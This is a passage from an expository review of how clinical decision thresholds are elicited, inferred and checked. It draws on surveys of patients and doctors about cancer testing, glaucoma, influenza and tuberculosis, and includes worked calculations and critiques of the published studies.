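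Tsalatsanis and colleagues object that the standard gamble is slow and complex, and can give biased results. Fusiak, Wolkenstein and Hoffmann (2025), in *Assessing patient preferences for medical decision making*, asked people to try it alongside four other methods in a German online survey about an imaginary progressive disease. Of the 258 people who started, 123 finished. They considered the standard gamble more complex than distributing 100 points among the features of a treatment, but better at expressing their preferences. Their favourite method was comparing pairs of treatments that differed in two features. Most respondents had a university degree, so patients with less education might find the gamble harder. The survey measured how acceptable the methods were, but did not test whether people would give the same answers again.

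### Patients who want a test at 1%

Banks, Hollinghurst and colleagues (2014) asked 3,469 people aged 40 or over, who were attending 26 general practices in England, whether they would choose to be tested for cancer in imaginary cases. Each participant read up to three short vignettes about possible bowel, lung or pancreatic cancer. Each vignette described the symptoms, the test, the likely treatment and the outlook, and gave the risk of cancer as 1%, 2%, 5% or 10%. In their first vignette, 88% of participants chose to be tested.

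*Using willingness-to-pay to establish patient preferences for cancer testing in primary care* (Hollinghurst, Banks and colleagues, 2016) breaks down the answers by risk and type of cancer.

| Risk of cancer | Colonoscopy for bowel cancer | Chest X-ray for lung cancer | Ultrasound and CT scan for pancreatic cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 81% | 92% | 90% |
| 2% | 85% | 93% | 91% |
| 5% | 86% | 92% | 92% |
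| 10% | 89% | 92% | 91% |

A tenfold increase in risk had almost no effect on demand for X-rays and scans, but it raised the share of people who accepted a colonoscopy, the most invasive of the tests, by eight percentage points. Banks and colleagues estimated that each additional percentage point of risk raised the odds of accepting a colonoscopy by 8%. Across all three cancers, the estimated increase in the odds of accepting a test was only 2%, which could have been due to chance.

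Someone who would accept a test at a 1% risk of cancer has a threshold of 1% or lower, so the study puts an upper limit on most participants' thresholds but does not measure them. Taken literally, these answers imply that most participants consider a missed cancer at least 99 times as bad as an unnecessary test. UK guidelines set the threshold for investigation at 3%, according to *Development and external validation of prediction algorithms to improve early diagnosis*.

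But the participants may not have been weighing these two errors. Most of them wanted tests for pancreatic cancer even though the vignette explained that early detection does not necessarily improve survival. They may have wanted reassurance. A clear result can benefit a person without cancer, and if the relief outweighs the discomfort of the test, H is no longer a harm and the person should accept the test at any risk of cancer, however low. *Factors affecting patient decisions to undergo testing for cancer symptoms*, an Australian interview study, supports this explanation. It found that worry about cancer strongly motivated people to be tested even when their symptoms carried a low risk, and that few participants worried about the risks of the tests.

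The answers in England were fairly stable. Hollinghurst and colleagues repeated the survey with 48 volunteers after two weeks, and 47 gave the same yes-or-no answer. But much of this agreement could arise by chance, because nearly everyone says yes. If 88% of people accepted each time, random answers would match for about 38 of the 48.

The researchers had hoped to find a threshold by asking how much people would pay for a test, since a person who wanted the test at both 1% and 10% might offer more at 10%. The average offer for a chest X-ray rose from £305 to £365, but the offer for a colonoscopy fell slightly, from £380 to £367. About a fifth of respondents would pay nothing, half of them because they did not believe they should pay for healthcare. When the survey was repeated, only 14 of 42 people named the same amount. Hollinghurst and colleagues suspect that people based their offers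 on what they thought a test cost, in which case the offers are of little use for finding a threshold.

*Patient preferences for investigating cancer-related symptoms in Australian general practice* found more reluctance to have tests than the English study did. Its 3,013 participants considered symptoms with about a 1% to 3% risk of cancer, but the researchers did not tell them the percentage. Participants were more inclined to decline a test when the risk was 1% or less, and waiting times and cost influenced their choices most. The English participants did not have to consider waiting times or cost when they answered yes or no. This may explain part of the difference, although the two studies also used different questions and symptoms.

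Some surveys ask about only one of the two errors. *Public preferences for using quantitative faecal immunochemical test versus colonoscopy* asked when people would choose a colonoscopy over a stool test that might miss a cancer. It concluded that the cut-off for the stool test should be low enough to reassure patients that the test is no more likely than a colonoscopy to miss a cancer. But the questions varied only the number of missed cancers, so respondents never had to decide how many unnecessary colonoscopies they would accept to avoid them. Dennison, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-based innovations in cancer screening and diagnosis*, surveyed 1,202 people in the UK and varied both sensitivity and specificity, so respondents had to consider false alarms as well as missed cancers.

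### Whether patients have to be asked

Vickers and colleagues think that patients should take part in decisions about their own care but need not help to set the range of thresholds for a study. Researchers have to determine whether doctors in general should use a model, and a wide enough range already allows for differences between patients. The urologist includes 15% because he has thought about men who dislike medical procedures. If the model is the best strategy everywhere from 5% to 20%, patients with thresholds of 7% and 15% should both rely on it, and the researchers do not need to know either threshold.

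Tsalatsanis and colleagues, including Vickers, also propose asking at the bedside. The doctor would state a threshold for the patient and use the decision curve to find the best strategy at that threshold. They recommend doing this for every patient in principle, since a doctor might act more aggressively for a young father than for an older man. For prostate biopsy, though, they expect most patients to be similar enough that asking each time would be impractical. In their example, the model is the best strategy for thresholds between about 8% and 43%, so it suits a doctor whose threshold is 17%, while one whose threshold is 46% would do better to biopsy no one.

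The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Asking an individual for a threshold can change the choice of strategy only if the best strategy changes within the range of thresholds. But even when everyone should use the model, a patient with a predicted risk of 10% still needs his own threshold to decide whether that risk is high enough for a biopsy.

The argument for not asking patients also requires a range of thresholds that includes the patients' own, and doctors may guess these wrongly. Devereaux and colleagues found that physicians were less willing than patients to accept bleeding to prevent strokes. Thresholds also varied widely within both groups, and none of the patient characteristics studied predicted them. A cancer study that started its range at the guideline threshold of 3% would leave out most of the participants in the English survey. A health service may still choose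 a higher threshold to protect other people on the waiting list, but that threshold would not reflect its patients' preferences.

Asking a sample of patients is enough to set a range of thresholds, but choosing treatment for one patient requires a reliable answer from that person. Sutphin, Wallace and Reed (2026), in *Means Can Be Deceiving*, asked 249 people what added risk of death they would accept to reduce the chance of a repeat procedure on their arteries. The threshold technique and a choice experiment gave averages of 13.8% and 13.0%, but the two results differed by more than two percentage points for 48% of individuals.

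Ozdemir, Veldwijk and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Patient Preferences*, argue that structured questions could help patients and doctors see which trade-offs matter to them, but are complex, which makes them hard to use in a clinic. The evidence that such questions improve decisions is still inconclusive. van Til, Peay and Osman (2026), in *A systematic review of quantitative health preference methods to support value clarification*, found positive results in individual studies, but the studies differed too much in design and reporting to support a general conclusion.

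## Inferring thresholds from decisions people make

An inferred threshold is one that a researcher estimates from the decisions people make in real or hypothetical cases. If a urologist recommends a biopsy to most men at 15% risk but to few at 5%, his threshold probably lies between the two, even if he cannot name it. Boland and Lehmann (2010), in *A new method for determining physician decision thresholds using empiric, uncertain recommendations*, prefer this approach because doctors recommend treatments every day but rarely put a number on a patient's risk.

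The method assumes that each doctor has such a threshold, as the threshold model in *How do physicians decide to treat* requires.

### From single doctors to a fitted curve

Eisenberg and Hershey published an early version of the method in *Derived thresholds* (1983). Doctors read descriptions of patients at varying risk, estimated each patient's probability of disease and said what they would do.

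Each doctor's answers only place the threshold within an interval, which makes groups hard to compare. Suppose three doctors' thresholds lie in the intervals 10–20%, 15–40% and 10–30%. An early way to summarise them was to report the range that could contain the most thresholds, here 15–20%, but no statistical test could compare two such ranges. *Comparing Aggregate Estimates of Derived Thresholds for Clinical Decisions* (Young, Eisenberg and colleagues, 1986) proposed averaging the midpoints instead. Here the midpoints of 15%, 27.5% and 20% average about 21%, and a standard test can compare this with another group's average.

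Plasencia, Alderman and colleagues (1992), in *A Method to Describe Physician Decision Thresholds and Its Application*, turned to logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to the share of doctors who act at each level of risk. If p is the probability of disease and q is the share who act, the curve is

ln[q/(1 − q)] = a + b × p

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of acting. When half the doctors act, q/(1 − q) is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the threshold is

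pt = −a/b.

Suppose 400 urologists each read about one man whose risk of cancer is 5%, 10%, 15% or 20%, with 100 urologists at each level.

| Risk of cancer | Urologists who would biopsy | Log odds of acting | Share on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15 of 100 | −1.73 | 15% |
| 10% | 40 of 100 | −0.41 | 40% |
| 15% | 70 of 100 | 0.85 | 71% |
| 20% | 90 of 100 | 2.20 | 90% |

A statistics program finds the values of a and b that make these choices most probable. With risk in percentage points, they are a = −3.02 and b = 0.26. The threshold is 3.02/0.26, or 11.6%, which gives a cost ratio of 7.6 to 1. On the fitted curve, a quarter of the urologists would act at a risk of 7.4% and three quarters at 15.9%.

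The 11.6% may not be any particular urologist's threshold. If each urologist applies their own fixed threshold, the curve shows how those thresholds are distributed, and 11.6% is the median. But the same curve would appear if every urologist had a threshold of 11.6% and applied it inconsistently. A researcher needs many choices from each urologist to tell these two explanations apart.

Answers from the same doctor tend to resemble one another, so an analyst who treats them as independent will usually overstate the precision of the results. *Vignette studies of medical choice and judgement* (Bachmann, Mühleisen and colleagues, 2008) reviewed 30 studies in which doctors, nurses or medical students responded to written cases. Twenty of them did not correct for this similarity between answers.

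The cases also need to include risks at which most people decline. In the English survey of cancer testing, most participants accepted a colonoscopy even at the lowest risk. Extrapolating from their answers to the risk at which half would accept gives a threshold of about −18%, which is impossible.

Plasencia and colleagues applied their method to 127 consecutive patients who had completed a treadmill test at two hospitals. A quarter of physicians diagnosed possible or definite coronary artery disease when its probability was 24%, half when it was 54% (95% confidence interval 43% to 70%) and three quarters when it was 82%. These are thresholds for diagnosis. A physician can record "possible" disease without treating it, so the 54% doesn't translate into a cost ratio for treatment.

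### US and Swiss doctors

Ebell, Locatelli and Senn (2015), in *A novel approach to the determination of clinical decision thresholds*, presented 200 clinicians with online cases of five common conditions and randomly varied the probability of disease. The clinicians could rule the disease out, order tests or rule it in. These three options have two thresholds between them, a test threshold and a treatment threshold, as in Pauker and Kassirer's model.

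The table converts the results into cost ratios. Acute coronary syndrome is a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, which includes heart attacks. The p-value is the probability of observing a difference at least this large if the two countries' thresholds were the same.

| Decision | US threshold | Swiss threshold | US cost ratio | Swiss cost ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test for influenza | 4.5% | 32% | 21 to 1 | 2.1 to 1 | below 0.001 |
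| Treat influenza | 55% | 68% | 0.82 to 1 | 0.47 to 1 | 0.11 |
| Test for acute coronary syndrome | 3.8% | 0.7% | 25 to 1 | 142 to 1 | 0.107 |
| Treat acute coronary syndrome | 76% | 58% | 0.32 to 1 | 0.72 to 1 | 0.005 |
| Treat pneumonia | 48% | 64% | 1.1 to 1 | 0.56 to 1 | 0.076 |

Only the differences in testing for influenza and treating acute coronary syndrome are clearly larger than chance would explain. The Swiss cost ratio for testing for acute coronary syndrome is almost six times the US one, but the underlying thresholds differ by only about three percentage points. The deep vein thrombosis and urinary tract infection cases gave no clear results, perhaps because they were poorly worded.

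The alternative to treating a suspected heart attack at once is to test first, as with the MRI scan for an ovarian tumour, so wrongly holding off treatment delays it. The US doctors' ratio of 0.32 to 1 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that they consider a missed heart attack less serious than an unnecessary treatment. At their threshold of 76%, treating someone who isn't having a heart attack is about three times as bad as making someone who is having one wait for a test. At the Swiss threshold of 58%, it is about 1.4 times as bad.

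US doctors may not consider a missed influenza case ten times as serious as Swiss doctors do, relative to an unnecessary test, even though the thresholds imply it. In *The impact of a rapid home test on telehealth decision-making for influenza*, Cai, Ebell and colleagues (2022) asked 202 US clinicians about patients who were consulting them remotely, and found a test threshold of about 24%, a cost ratio of 3.2 to 1. Cai and colleagues think this threshold was higher than in the 2015 cases because the patient now had to travel to be examined, whereas in 2015 the patient was already in the office and the doctor only had to order a rapid test. Swiss doctors may likewise have had a less convenient test in mind, and Ebell and colleagues suggest that differences between healthcare systems could explain the gap between the two countries.

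### A threshold for each glaucoma specialist

Boland and Lehmann collected enough choices to estimate a threshold for each doctor. They had 58 members of the American Glaucoma Society review 50 simulated patients with raised eye pressure, which can lead to glaucoma and blindness. The specialists saw each patient's sex and six risk factors, including age, eye pressure and corneal thickness, but not the patient's five-year risk of glaucoma, which the researchers had calculated from a published equation.

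The specialists rated how likely they were to recommend treatment on a seven-point scale from "Definitely No" to "Definitely Yes". Boland and Lehmann merged the ratings into No, Unsure and Yes, and analysed them by ordinal regression, which extends logistic regression to ordered answers. For each specialist, it fits two curves with the same slope:

Log odds of answering Unsure or Yes = u + b × p

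Log odds of answering Yes = y + b × p

The threshold is the risk at which Yes and No are equally likely. The log odds of No are −(u + b × p), and setting these equal to the log odds of Yes gives

pt = −(u + y)/(2b).

Suppose that for one specialist u = −1, y = −3 and b = 0.1 per percentage point. She has a 50% chance of giving an answer other than No when the risk is 10%, and a 50% chance of answering Yes when it is 30%. Her threshold is the midpoint, 20%. An analyst who allowed only yes or no answers would not have learned that she is often unsure when the risk is between 10% and 30%.

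Boland and Lehmann excluded two specialists who reported treating everyone whose pressure exceeded 21 mmHg. The average threshold of the other 56 was 23%, a cost ratio of 3.3 to 1, but the most common values were between 10% and 20%. Some specialists would have treated nearly all the patients and others almost none. Boland and Lehmann fitted a smooth distribution to the thresholds, with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. Thresholds within one standard deviation of its mean range from about 10% to 34%, or cost ratios from 9 to 1 down to 2 to 1.

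Some of the highest thresholds are guesses. Three specialists never recommended treatment, so their thresholds must have been above the highest risk in the cases. Boland and Lehmann set these thresholds halfway between that risk and 100%, which they admit is somewhat arbitrary. This choice puts all three at 50% or more and raises the average threshold by at least 1.5 percentage points.

The treatment thresholds usually suggested for these patients were 15%, from expert opinion, and 10%, from a decision analysis. Boland and Lehmann take the similarity between these figures and the most common values as support for their method. This support is weak because the thresholds ranged so widely that they were likely to include the recommended ones, and because a doctor can arrive at a conventional figure for the wrong reasons.

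### Values and beliefs

If a doctor thinks failing to treat a real case is four times as bad as treating someone unnecessarily, his threshold is 20%. But if he believes every patient's risk is twice what it really is, he will treat anyone whose true risk is at least 10%. A researcher who calculates the true risks and fits a curve to his choices will infer a threshold of 10%, and conclude that he considers a missed case nine times as bad as unnecessary treatment. A colleague who judges risk correctly and really does hold that view would make the same choices, so more cases of the same kind would not help the researcher tell the two doctors apart.

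The distinction matters for decision curve analysis because a prediction model replaces the doctor's guess with a probability. If a calibrated model gives a patient a 15% risk and both doctors trust it, the colleague will treat the patient and the first doctor will not. The right threshold for judging the model's value to the first doctor is 20%, even though we would infer 10% from his past choices.

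Doctors do misjudge risk by this much. The clinicians in the telehealth study estimated the probability of influenza before they saw the calculated figure. Only 23% of their estimates were within a quarter of that figure, while 56% were higher and 21% lower. The glaucoma specialists also had to judge risk unaided, and 31 of the 58 never used a risk calculator in practice. If they underestimated the patients' risk, the average of 23% overstates the threshold they would apply to a calculated probability. Given one patient who develops glaucoma and one who doesn't, the calculator itself assigns the higher risk to the right patient only about 70% of the time.

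Eisenberg and Hershey's approach partly avoids the problem by using the doctor's own estimates. The first doctor in the example would call a true 10% risk 20%, and the researcher would infer the correct threshold. Boland and Lehmann object that such thresholds are hard to compare between doctors, since one doctor's 20% may be another's 10%. The comparison can still be informative if the researcher also looks at what the doctors do. Young, Fried and colleagues (1987), in *Do Cardiologists Have Higher Thresholds for Recommending Coronary Arteriography Than Family Physicians?*, studied 235 doctors' decisions about hypothetical patients with chest pain. Cardiologists had a higher threshold for arteriography, an X-ray of the heart's arteries. They also recommended it for fewer patients than family physicians did, which suggests that they were less willing to use it. If they had only been using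 bigger numbers for the same risks, the two groups would have recommended it equally often.

A researcher can also tell doctors the probability of disease and record what they decide. Cai, Ebell and Russo (2022), in *A Quantitative Study of the Decision Threshold*, did this with 117 US clinicians, who each considered seven patients with a sore throat. The clinicians were given a probability of infectious mononucleosis (glandular fever), ranging from 1% to 30%, and decided whether to order a rapid blood test. At 1%, 92.6% declined to test, compared with 0.8% at 25% to 30%. The fitted threshold was 9.5%, a cost ratio of about 9.5 to 1. The confidence interval of 8.2% to 10.9% is for the group's threshold, and individual clinicians may differ by much more.

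Clinicians with more than ten years in practice had a threshold of 10.5%, compared with 7.3% for the rest. All the clinicians received the same probabilities, so different estimates of risk are a less likely explanation for the difference than in the glaucoma study. Cai and colleagues suggest that experienced clinicians are more confident about ruling out the disease without a test.

This design comes closest to measuring the cost ratio, provided doctors believe the number and use it. The telehealth study suggests they only partly do. After their first decisions, the clinicians received a new probability based on a prediction rule and the result of a home test. When the new probability crossed one of the group's thresholds, they changed 62% of their decisions. When it did not, the model predicts no change, but they changed 31%. Some of these departures may be reasonable, since a clinician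 whose own threshold differs from the group's would switch at a different point. Others may come from clinicians who kept to their first impression or distrusted the rule.

### Habit, payment and fear of blame

A doctor who knows the exact probability may still base the decision on something else. The two specialists who treated everyone above 21 mmHg were following a rule about eye pressure, and Boland and Lehmann knew this only because they had asked. If a doctor follows such a rule without mentioning it, the decisions will still produce a curve, since patients with high pressure also tend to have a higher risk, but the resulting threshold will be a poor measure of how the doctor weighs the two errors.

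Plasencia and colleagues found that a positive treadmill test and whether the patient smoked influenced physicians, even after allowing for the probability of disease. That probability already took the treadmill test into account, so the physicians may have counted the test twice. Or they may have looked for a positive result out of habit before making the diagnosis.

How doctors are paid may also matter. *Diagnostic test use in different practice settings* compared how US cardiologists at a university, in community practice and at a health maintenance organisation (an insurer that provides care to its members, usually for a fixed fee) rated the same kind of case summaries. Community cardiologists saw more need for angiography than either other group. A doctor who earns a fee for each procedure has a reason to do more of them, which would lower the inferred threshold without any change in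 the patient's interests. But the community cardiologists also recommended bypass surgery for a wider range of patients, which would make angiography more useful to them, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference was due to money.

Fear of blame has a similar effect. Suppose the harm of unnecessary treatment is 1 and the benefit of necessary treatment is 4, so that the threshold is 20%. If the doctor also expects a complaint or lawsuit after a missed case, and this is as bad for him as another 5 units of harm, he will act as though the benefit were 9. His threshold falls to 10%. His choices then reflect a benefit-to-harm ratio of 9 to 1, but 5 of the 9 units represent protection for himself. An analyst who wants a threshold based on patients' interests should exclude those 5 units, but the regression can't separate them from the benefit to patients.

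### Choices without consequences

One reason to infer thresholds from real decisions is that they show what people do when their choices have consequences, which survey answers don't. Most of the decisions in this research, however, were hypothetical. No one lost their sight because a glaucoma specialist withheld treatment, and Boland and Lehmann offered participants $150 whatever they recommended. The clinicians in the mononucleosis study didn't have to face a worried parent or explain a missed diagnosis. Participants' answers in these studies are closer to stated thresholds, obtained through a series of easier questions.

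Bachmann and colleagues found that only six of their 30 studies compared the answers with any outside reference, such as a guideline, patients' records or a clinical study. They agree that researchers still need to find out whether people act in real cases as they say they would in hypothetical ones. Comparing inferred thresholds with data on patients' outcomes is a separate test, because doctors may behave consistently and still treat too many people or too few.

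Plasencia and colleagues used real patients, whose risk they could not vary at random, so smoking and test results varied along with it. They also could not know what probability each physician had in mind. Cai and colleagues propose watching clinicians in real consultations and asking them to estimate each patient's probability of mononucleosis. The decisions would then have real consequences, but patients' expectations could also influence them, since a clinician may give in to those expectations even when he thinks the test unnecessary.

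## Testing whether an elicited threshold is credible

A researcher can test a doctor's stated threshold by asking the same doctor how often the disease and its treatment cause harm, calculating the threshold those answers imply and comparing the two. In 2007 Basinga and colleagues did this in Rwanda with 18 clinicians and 10 public health specialists. They asked about patients with suspected tuberculosis of the lungs but no visible bacteria in their sputum. Microscopy misses many cases, so doctors have to decide whether to treat such patients without proof of the disease.

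The median stated threshold was 52.5%. The respondents also estimated the risks of death and illness from the disease and from the drugs, the cost of treatment, and how much each kind of harm would weigh on them. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) lists the thresholds that Basinga and colleagues calculated from these answers and from published data.

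| Method | Threshold | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 52.5% | 0.9 to 1 |
| Respondents' estimates of death and illness, with cost and regret | 11.9% | 7.4 to 1 |
| Respondents' estimates of death and illness only | 2.8% | 35 to 1 |
| Published rates of death and illness only | 2.7% | 36 to 1 |

A threshold of 52.5% implies that treating someone who does not have tuberculosis is slightly worse than failing to treat someone who does. The respondents' own estimates of death and illness imply that failing to treat is 35 times as bad as treating unnecessarily. Published rates give almost the same threshold as these estimates, so de Rooij and colleagues conclude that the respondents knew the individual risks well enough but did not combine them correctly.

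The public health specialists' median figures were $20 for a course of treatment and $500 for a life, while the clinicians' were $300 and $5,000. This difference hardly affects the threshold, because treatment costs a similar share of the value of a life in both groups, 4% for the specialists and 6% for the clinicians. At those ratios, 100 unnecessary treatments cost as much as four to six lives are worth, which could account for much of the rise from 2.8% to 11.9%.

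### Four methods in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh

Sreeramareddy, Rahman and colleagues (2014), in *Intuitive weights of harm for therapeutic decision making in smear-negative pulmonary Tuberculosis*, put similar questions to 242 doctors in three countries. Most of the doctors were young, with a median of three years' experience. The paper quotes 2.8% as the Rwandan figure from the literature, but that figure comes from the respondents' own estimates.

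Their calculation adds the risk of death to the risk of serious illness, after multiplying the latter by the share of full health that the illness takes away. The doctors' median answers for that share were 25% for untreated tuberculosis and 60% for serious side effects. According to the published rates that Sreeramareddy and colleagues collected, the untreated disease kills 55% of patients and leaves 19% ill, while the drugs kill 0.09% and make 5.8% ill. For every 100 people, the harms are then

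Not treating people who have tuberculosis: 55 + 0.25 × 19 = 59.8

Treating people who do not: 0.09 + 0.60 × 5.8 = 3.6

The threshold is 3.6/(3.6 + 59.8), or about 5.7%. Sreeramareddy and colleagues calculated a ratio for each doctor and took the median, which gives 5.9%.

| Method | Median cost ratio | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors rate the two errors on a ten-point scale | 3 to 1 | 25% |
| Published rates | 16 to 1 | 5.9% |
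| Doctors' own estimates of the rates | 33 to 1 | 2.9% |
| Doctors' own estimates, multiplied by regret | 49 to 1 | 2.0% |

The doctors put the risk of dying from treatment at 0.7%, almost eight times the published rate, and the risk of serious illness from treatment at 1.5%, about a quarter of the published rate. The second mistake outweighs the first, so treatment looks safer than it is, and the doctors' own estimates give a lower threshold than the published rates do. The overestimated risk of death, which Sreeramareddy and colleagues emphasise, therefore cannot explain why the rated threshold is so high.

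The rating scale is a better explanation. A doctor who rates the two errors with whole numbers from 1 to 10 can express a ratio of at most 10 to 1, which corresponds to a threshold of 9%. Sreeramareddy and colleagues let respondents go above 10 but expected many to stop there. A doctor who considered a missed case 16 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment could record that only by going above 10.

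An earlier survey by Moreira and colleagues, *Weighing harm in therapeutic decisions of smear-negative pulmonary tuberculosis* (2009), has the same limitation. Its respondents, 81 clinicians in Ecuador, Laos, Nepal and Rwanda, rated the harm of an unnecessary treatment at 4.5 and the harm of a missed case at 10, which gives a threshold of 4.5/14.5, or 31%. The median of their individual ratios of missed-case harm to treatment harm was 2 to 1, a threshold of 33%. The ratio calculated from their own estimates of the risks was 64 to 1, a threshold of 1.5%, and the ratio calculated from published rates was 30 to 1, a threshold of 3.2%. Experienced clinicians came no closer to the calculated ratio than beginners.

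### How firm the calculated figure is

A gap between a stated and a calculated threshold does not show which one is wrong. *Weighing harm in therapeutic decisions in pulmonary tuberculosis* (Moreira, Bisig and colleagues, 2007), the first conference presentation of a survey of clinicians, reported a ratio of 97 to 1 based on published rates. Two years later that ratio was 30 to 1, which raised the calculated threshold from 1% to 3.2%. The clinicians' intuitive ratio was 2 to 1 both times.

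The South Asian calculation is just as sensitive to its inputs. Studies of serious illness from tuberculosis drugs report rates between 1.8% and 12.5%, and using these in the formula instead of 5.8% gives thresholds from 2% to 11%. The formula also assumes that treatment prevents all the harm of the disease. If it prevented only half, the threshold would be 11%, or 20% with the 12.5% rate of drug-related illness. This makes a stated threshold of 25% harder to dismiss, but 52.5% is still far outside the range.

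de Rooij and colleagues defend the higher figures. They argue that the calculations leave out harms that are hard to measure, such as the burden on clinics of treating many people unnecessarily. A patient with a 5% chance of tuberculosis may also show signs of another illness that the doctor should treat first. If researchers counted these harms, the calculated threshold might match the intuitive one.

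The formula shows how large the missing harms would have to be. With a benefit of 59.8 per 100 people treated, a threshold of 25% requires 100 unnecessary treatments to do as much harm as 20 deaths, and a threshold of 52.5% requires them to do as much harm as 66. Missed diagnoses and crowded clinics might conceivably account for harm equal to 20 deaths, at least where resources are very short, but it's difficult to see how they could account for 66.

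The respondents may also have had a different decision in mind. De Rooij and colleagues describe a South African study in which Boyles and colleagues presented doctors with hypothetical HIV patients who might have tuberculosis. The treatment threshold was 3.4% for an unstable hospital patient and 79.6% for a stable one. For the stable patient, not treating today probably means waiting for more evidence, which does little harm. The calculated thresholds, however, assume that the patient is never treated and has a 55% chance of dying. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* similarly notes that the threshold changes as a patient's condition improves or deteriorates. A doctor in Rwanda who said 52.5% may have been thinking of a patient who could come back next week.

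### Doctors who had been told the rule

In *How do physicians decide to treat*, Djulbegovic and colleagues tested whether doctors follow the threshold model when someone explains it to them. They gave 41 participants, nearly all practising physicians, three cases of suspected pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs) and three of acute myeloid leukaemia. The instructions for the first case of each disease stated the probability above which treatment was justified. In the embolism cases, the probability of a clot was always 50%, but the ratio of benefit to harm varied with the patient's risk of bleeding.

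| Embolism case | Benefit-to-harm ratio | Calculated threshold | Physicians who would treat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium bleeding risk | 3 to 1 | 25% | 98% |
| High bleeding risk | 1 to 1 | 50% | 39% |
| Low bleeding risk | 10 to 1 | 9% | 100% |

The physicians responded to the harms in the right direction. In the leukaemia cases, too, 66% chose treatment in the base case, compared with 20% when the threshold was higher and 88% when it was lower. A threshold that stayed the same when the treatment became three times as dangerous would be much less credible.

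Djulbegovic and colleagues then compared three explanations of the decisions. The expected-utility model uses the published benefits and harms. The regret model uses the physician's own ratings of the regret of omission and of commission. The dual-processing model combines the two, on the theory that people decide partly by calculation and partly by intuition. Its threshold is

T × [1 + γ/(2(1 − γ)) × (H1/H2) × (1 − B1/H1)]

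Here T is the expected-utility threshold, H2 is the published harm, B1 and H1 are the benefit and harm as the physician feels them, and γ is the influence of intuition, from 0 to 1. If T is 25%, γ is 0.5, the felt harm equals the published harm and the felt benefit is half the felt harm, the threshold rises to 31%. *Dual processing model of medical decision-making* illustrates that intuition can also lower the threshold when the benefit feels larger than the harm.

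Of the 246 decisions, the expected-utility model matched 168, the regret model 187 and the dual-processing model 208. The paper swaps two odds ratios in both its abstract and its results. It reports that the odds of a match were 1.75 times as high for dual processing as for expected utility (95% confidence interval 1.67 to 4.08), and 2.61 times as high as for regret (1.11 to 2.77). The counts give odds of 208 to 38 for dual processing and 168 to 78 for expected utility, a ratio of about 2.5, so 2.61 belongs to the comparison with expected utility. The ratio of dual processing to regret is about 1.7.

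Even with the numbers in the right places, the comparison is unfair to expected utility. In the high-bleeding case, the probability and the threshold were both 50%, so treating and not treating were equally good. The paper still counts the 25 physicians who withheld treatment as disagreeing with the theory. It does the same in two leukaemia cases, where the probability and the threshold were both 75% in one and both 33% in the other. These three cases account for 63 of the theory's 78 failures. In the other three cases, by the paper's scoring, expected utility and regret each match 108 of 123 decisions, and dual processing matches 105.

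The leukaemia base case is also doubtful. Its printed benefit-to-harm ratio of 0.5 gives a treatment threshold of 67%. The stated probability is 50%, so expected utility favours not treating, but the paper counts the 27 physicians who chose treatment as following expected utility. Counting the other 14 instead would lower the paper's total from 108 to 95.

The evidence from Djulbegovic and colleagues does not support their conclusion that physicians do not accept expected utility as the best way to decide, even when told what it recommends. The regret formula is the ordinary threshold formula with the physician's own weights, so a physician who maximised expected utility according to personal values would fit the regret model. The expected-utility model gives all 41 physicians the same threshold in each case, so it cannot explain why they disagree with one another.

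### Country, specialty and role

*Decision threshold models in medical decision making* (Scarffe, Coates and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 95 articles on thresholds that went beyond the standard expected-utility model. The table shows how many of them tested whether a characteristic of the decision-maker was related to the threshold.

| Characteristic | Articles that tested it | Articles with a statistically significant difference |
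|---|---|---|
| Country | 6 | 5 |
| Medical specialty | 12 | 10 |
| Doctor or patient | 3 | 3 |
| Trainee or senior doctor | 3 | 2 |
| Years in practice | 7 | 5 |
| Gender | 7 | 3 |

These counts suggest that a threshold from one specialty or country may not suit another, but they do not show how large the differences were or which group had the higher threshold, and the articles cover many different diseases. The three comparisons of doctors with patients are too few for a firm conclusion, but they are a reason not to substitute doctors' answers for patients'.

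The tuberculosis survey in South Asia shows how hard such differences are to interpret. The median ratios from the doctors' ratings were 8 to 1 in India, 2 to 1 in Pakistan and 1.4 to 1 in Bangladesh, which correspond to thresholds of 11%, 33% and 42%. But the typical Pakistani respondent was 24 years old with one year of experience, while the typical Bangladeshi respondent was 34 with nine. Only the Bangladeshi sample included doctors from primary care centres. Nationality, age and workplace could each explain part of the difference.

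### Guidelines as a benchmark

An official guideline is an imperfect check on a doctor's answer, because guidelines can be wrong too. Wynants and colleagues cite later, more detailed analyses of harms and benefits, which found that the disputed American risk threshold for preventing heart disease, mainly with statins, is still too low even after a guideline raised it. A doctor who would treat only at a higher risk than the guideline's threshold may therefore be right.

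A modest disagreement about side effects can cause such a dispute. If a later study estimated the harm of the imaginary heart drug's side effects at 2% instead of 1%, the drug's threshold would double from 10% to 20%, and many people would have taken it on a committee's advice when they should not have.

Guidelines can also influence the answers an analyst wants to check. In Moreira's survey, doctors from Laos consistently gave an unnecessary tuberculosis treatment the maximum harm rating of 10. Moreira and colleagues suspected that this was because strict national rules required a positive sputum test before treatment. If so, the ratings reflect those rules, and agreement between the two is not evidence that either is right.

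### Errors and values

An analyst who uses a mistakenly high threshold in a decision curve will recommend the wrong strategy. But a high threshold may instead reflect something the respondent cares about that the formula omits, in which case correcting it would replace the respondent's judgement with the analyst's.

One possible mistake is omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by not acting. Scarffe and colleagues trace the idea's use in medicine to early research by Ritov and Baron on reluctance to vaccinate. A parent with this bias might refuse a vaccine that could kill one child in a million, even if the disease would kill ten in a million. Similarly, a doctor might dread a death from tuberculosis drugs more than a death from tuberculosis.

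de Rooij and colleagues think this happens with tuberculosis, but the surveys give little support. They point out that doctors regret a death from unnecessary treatment more than a death from justified treatment. Both deaths result from acting, so the comparison says nothing about omission. The South Asian doctors did rate the relevant pair. Compared with a natural death, they gave a regret of 4 to a death from withholding treatment and 3 to a death from unnecessary treatment, which is the reverse of omission bias. That is why including regret lowered their threshold from 2.9% to 2.0%. In Rwanda the threshold rose from 2.8% to 11.9%, but that calculation added cost as well as regret, so the rise cannot be put down to regret alone.

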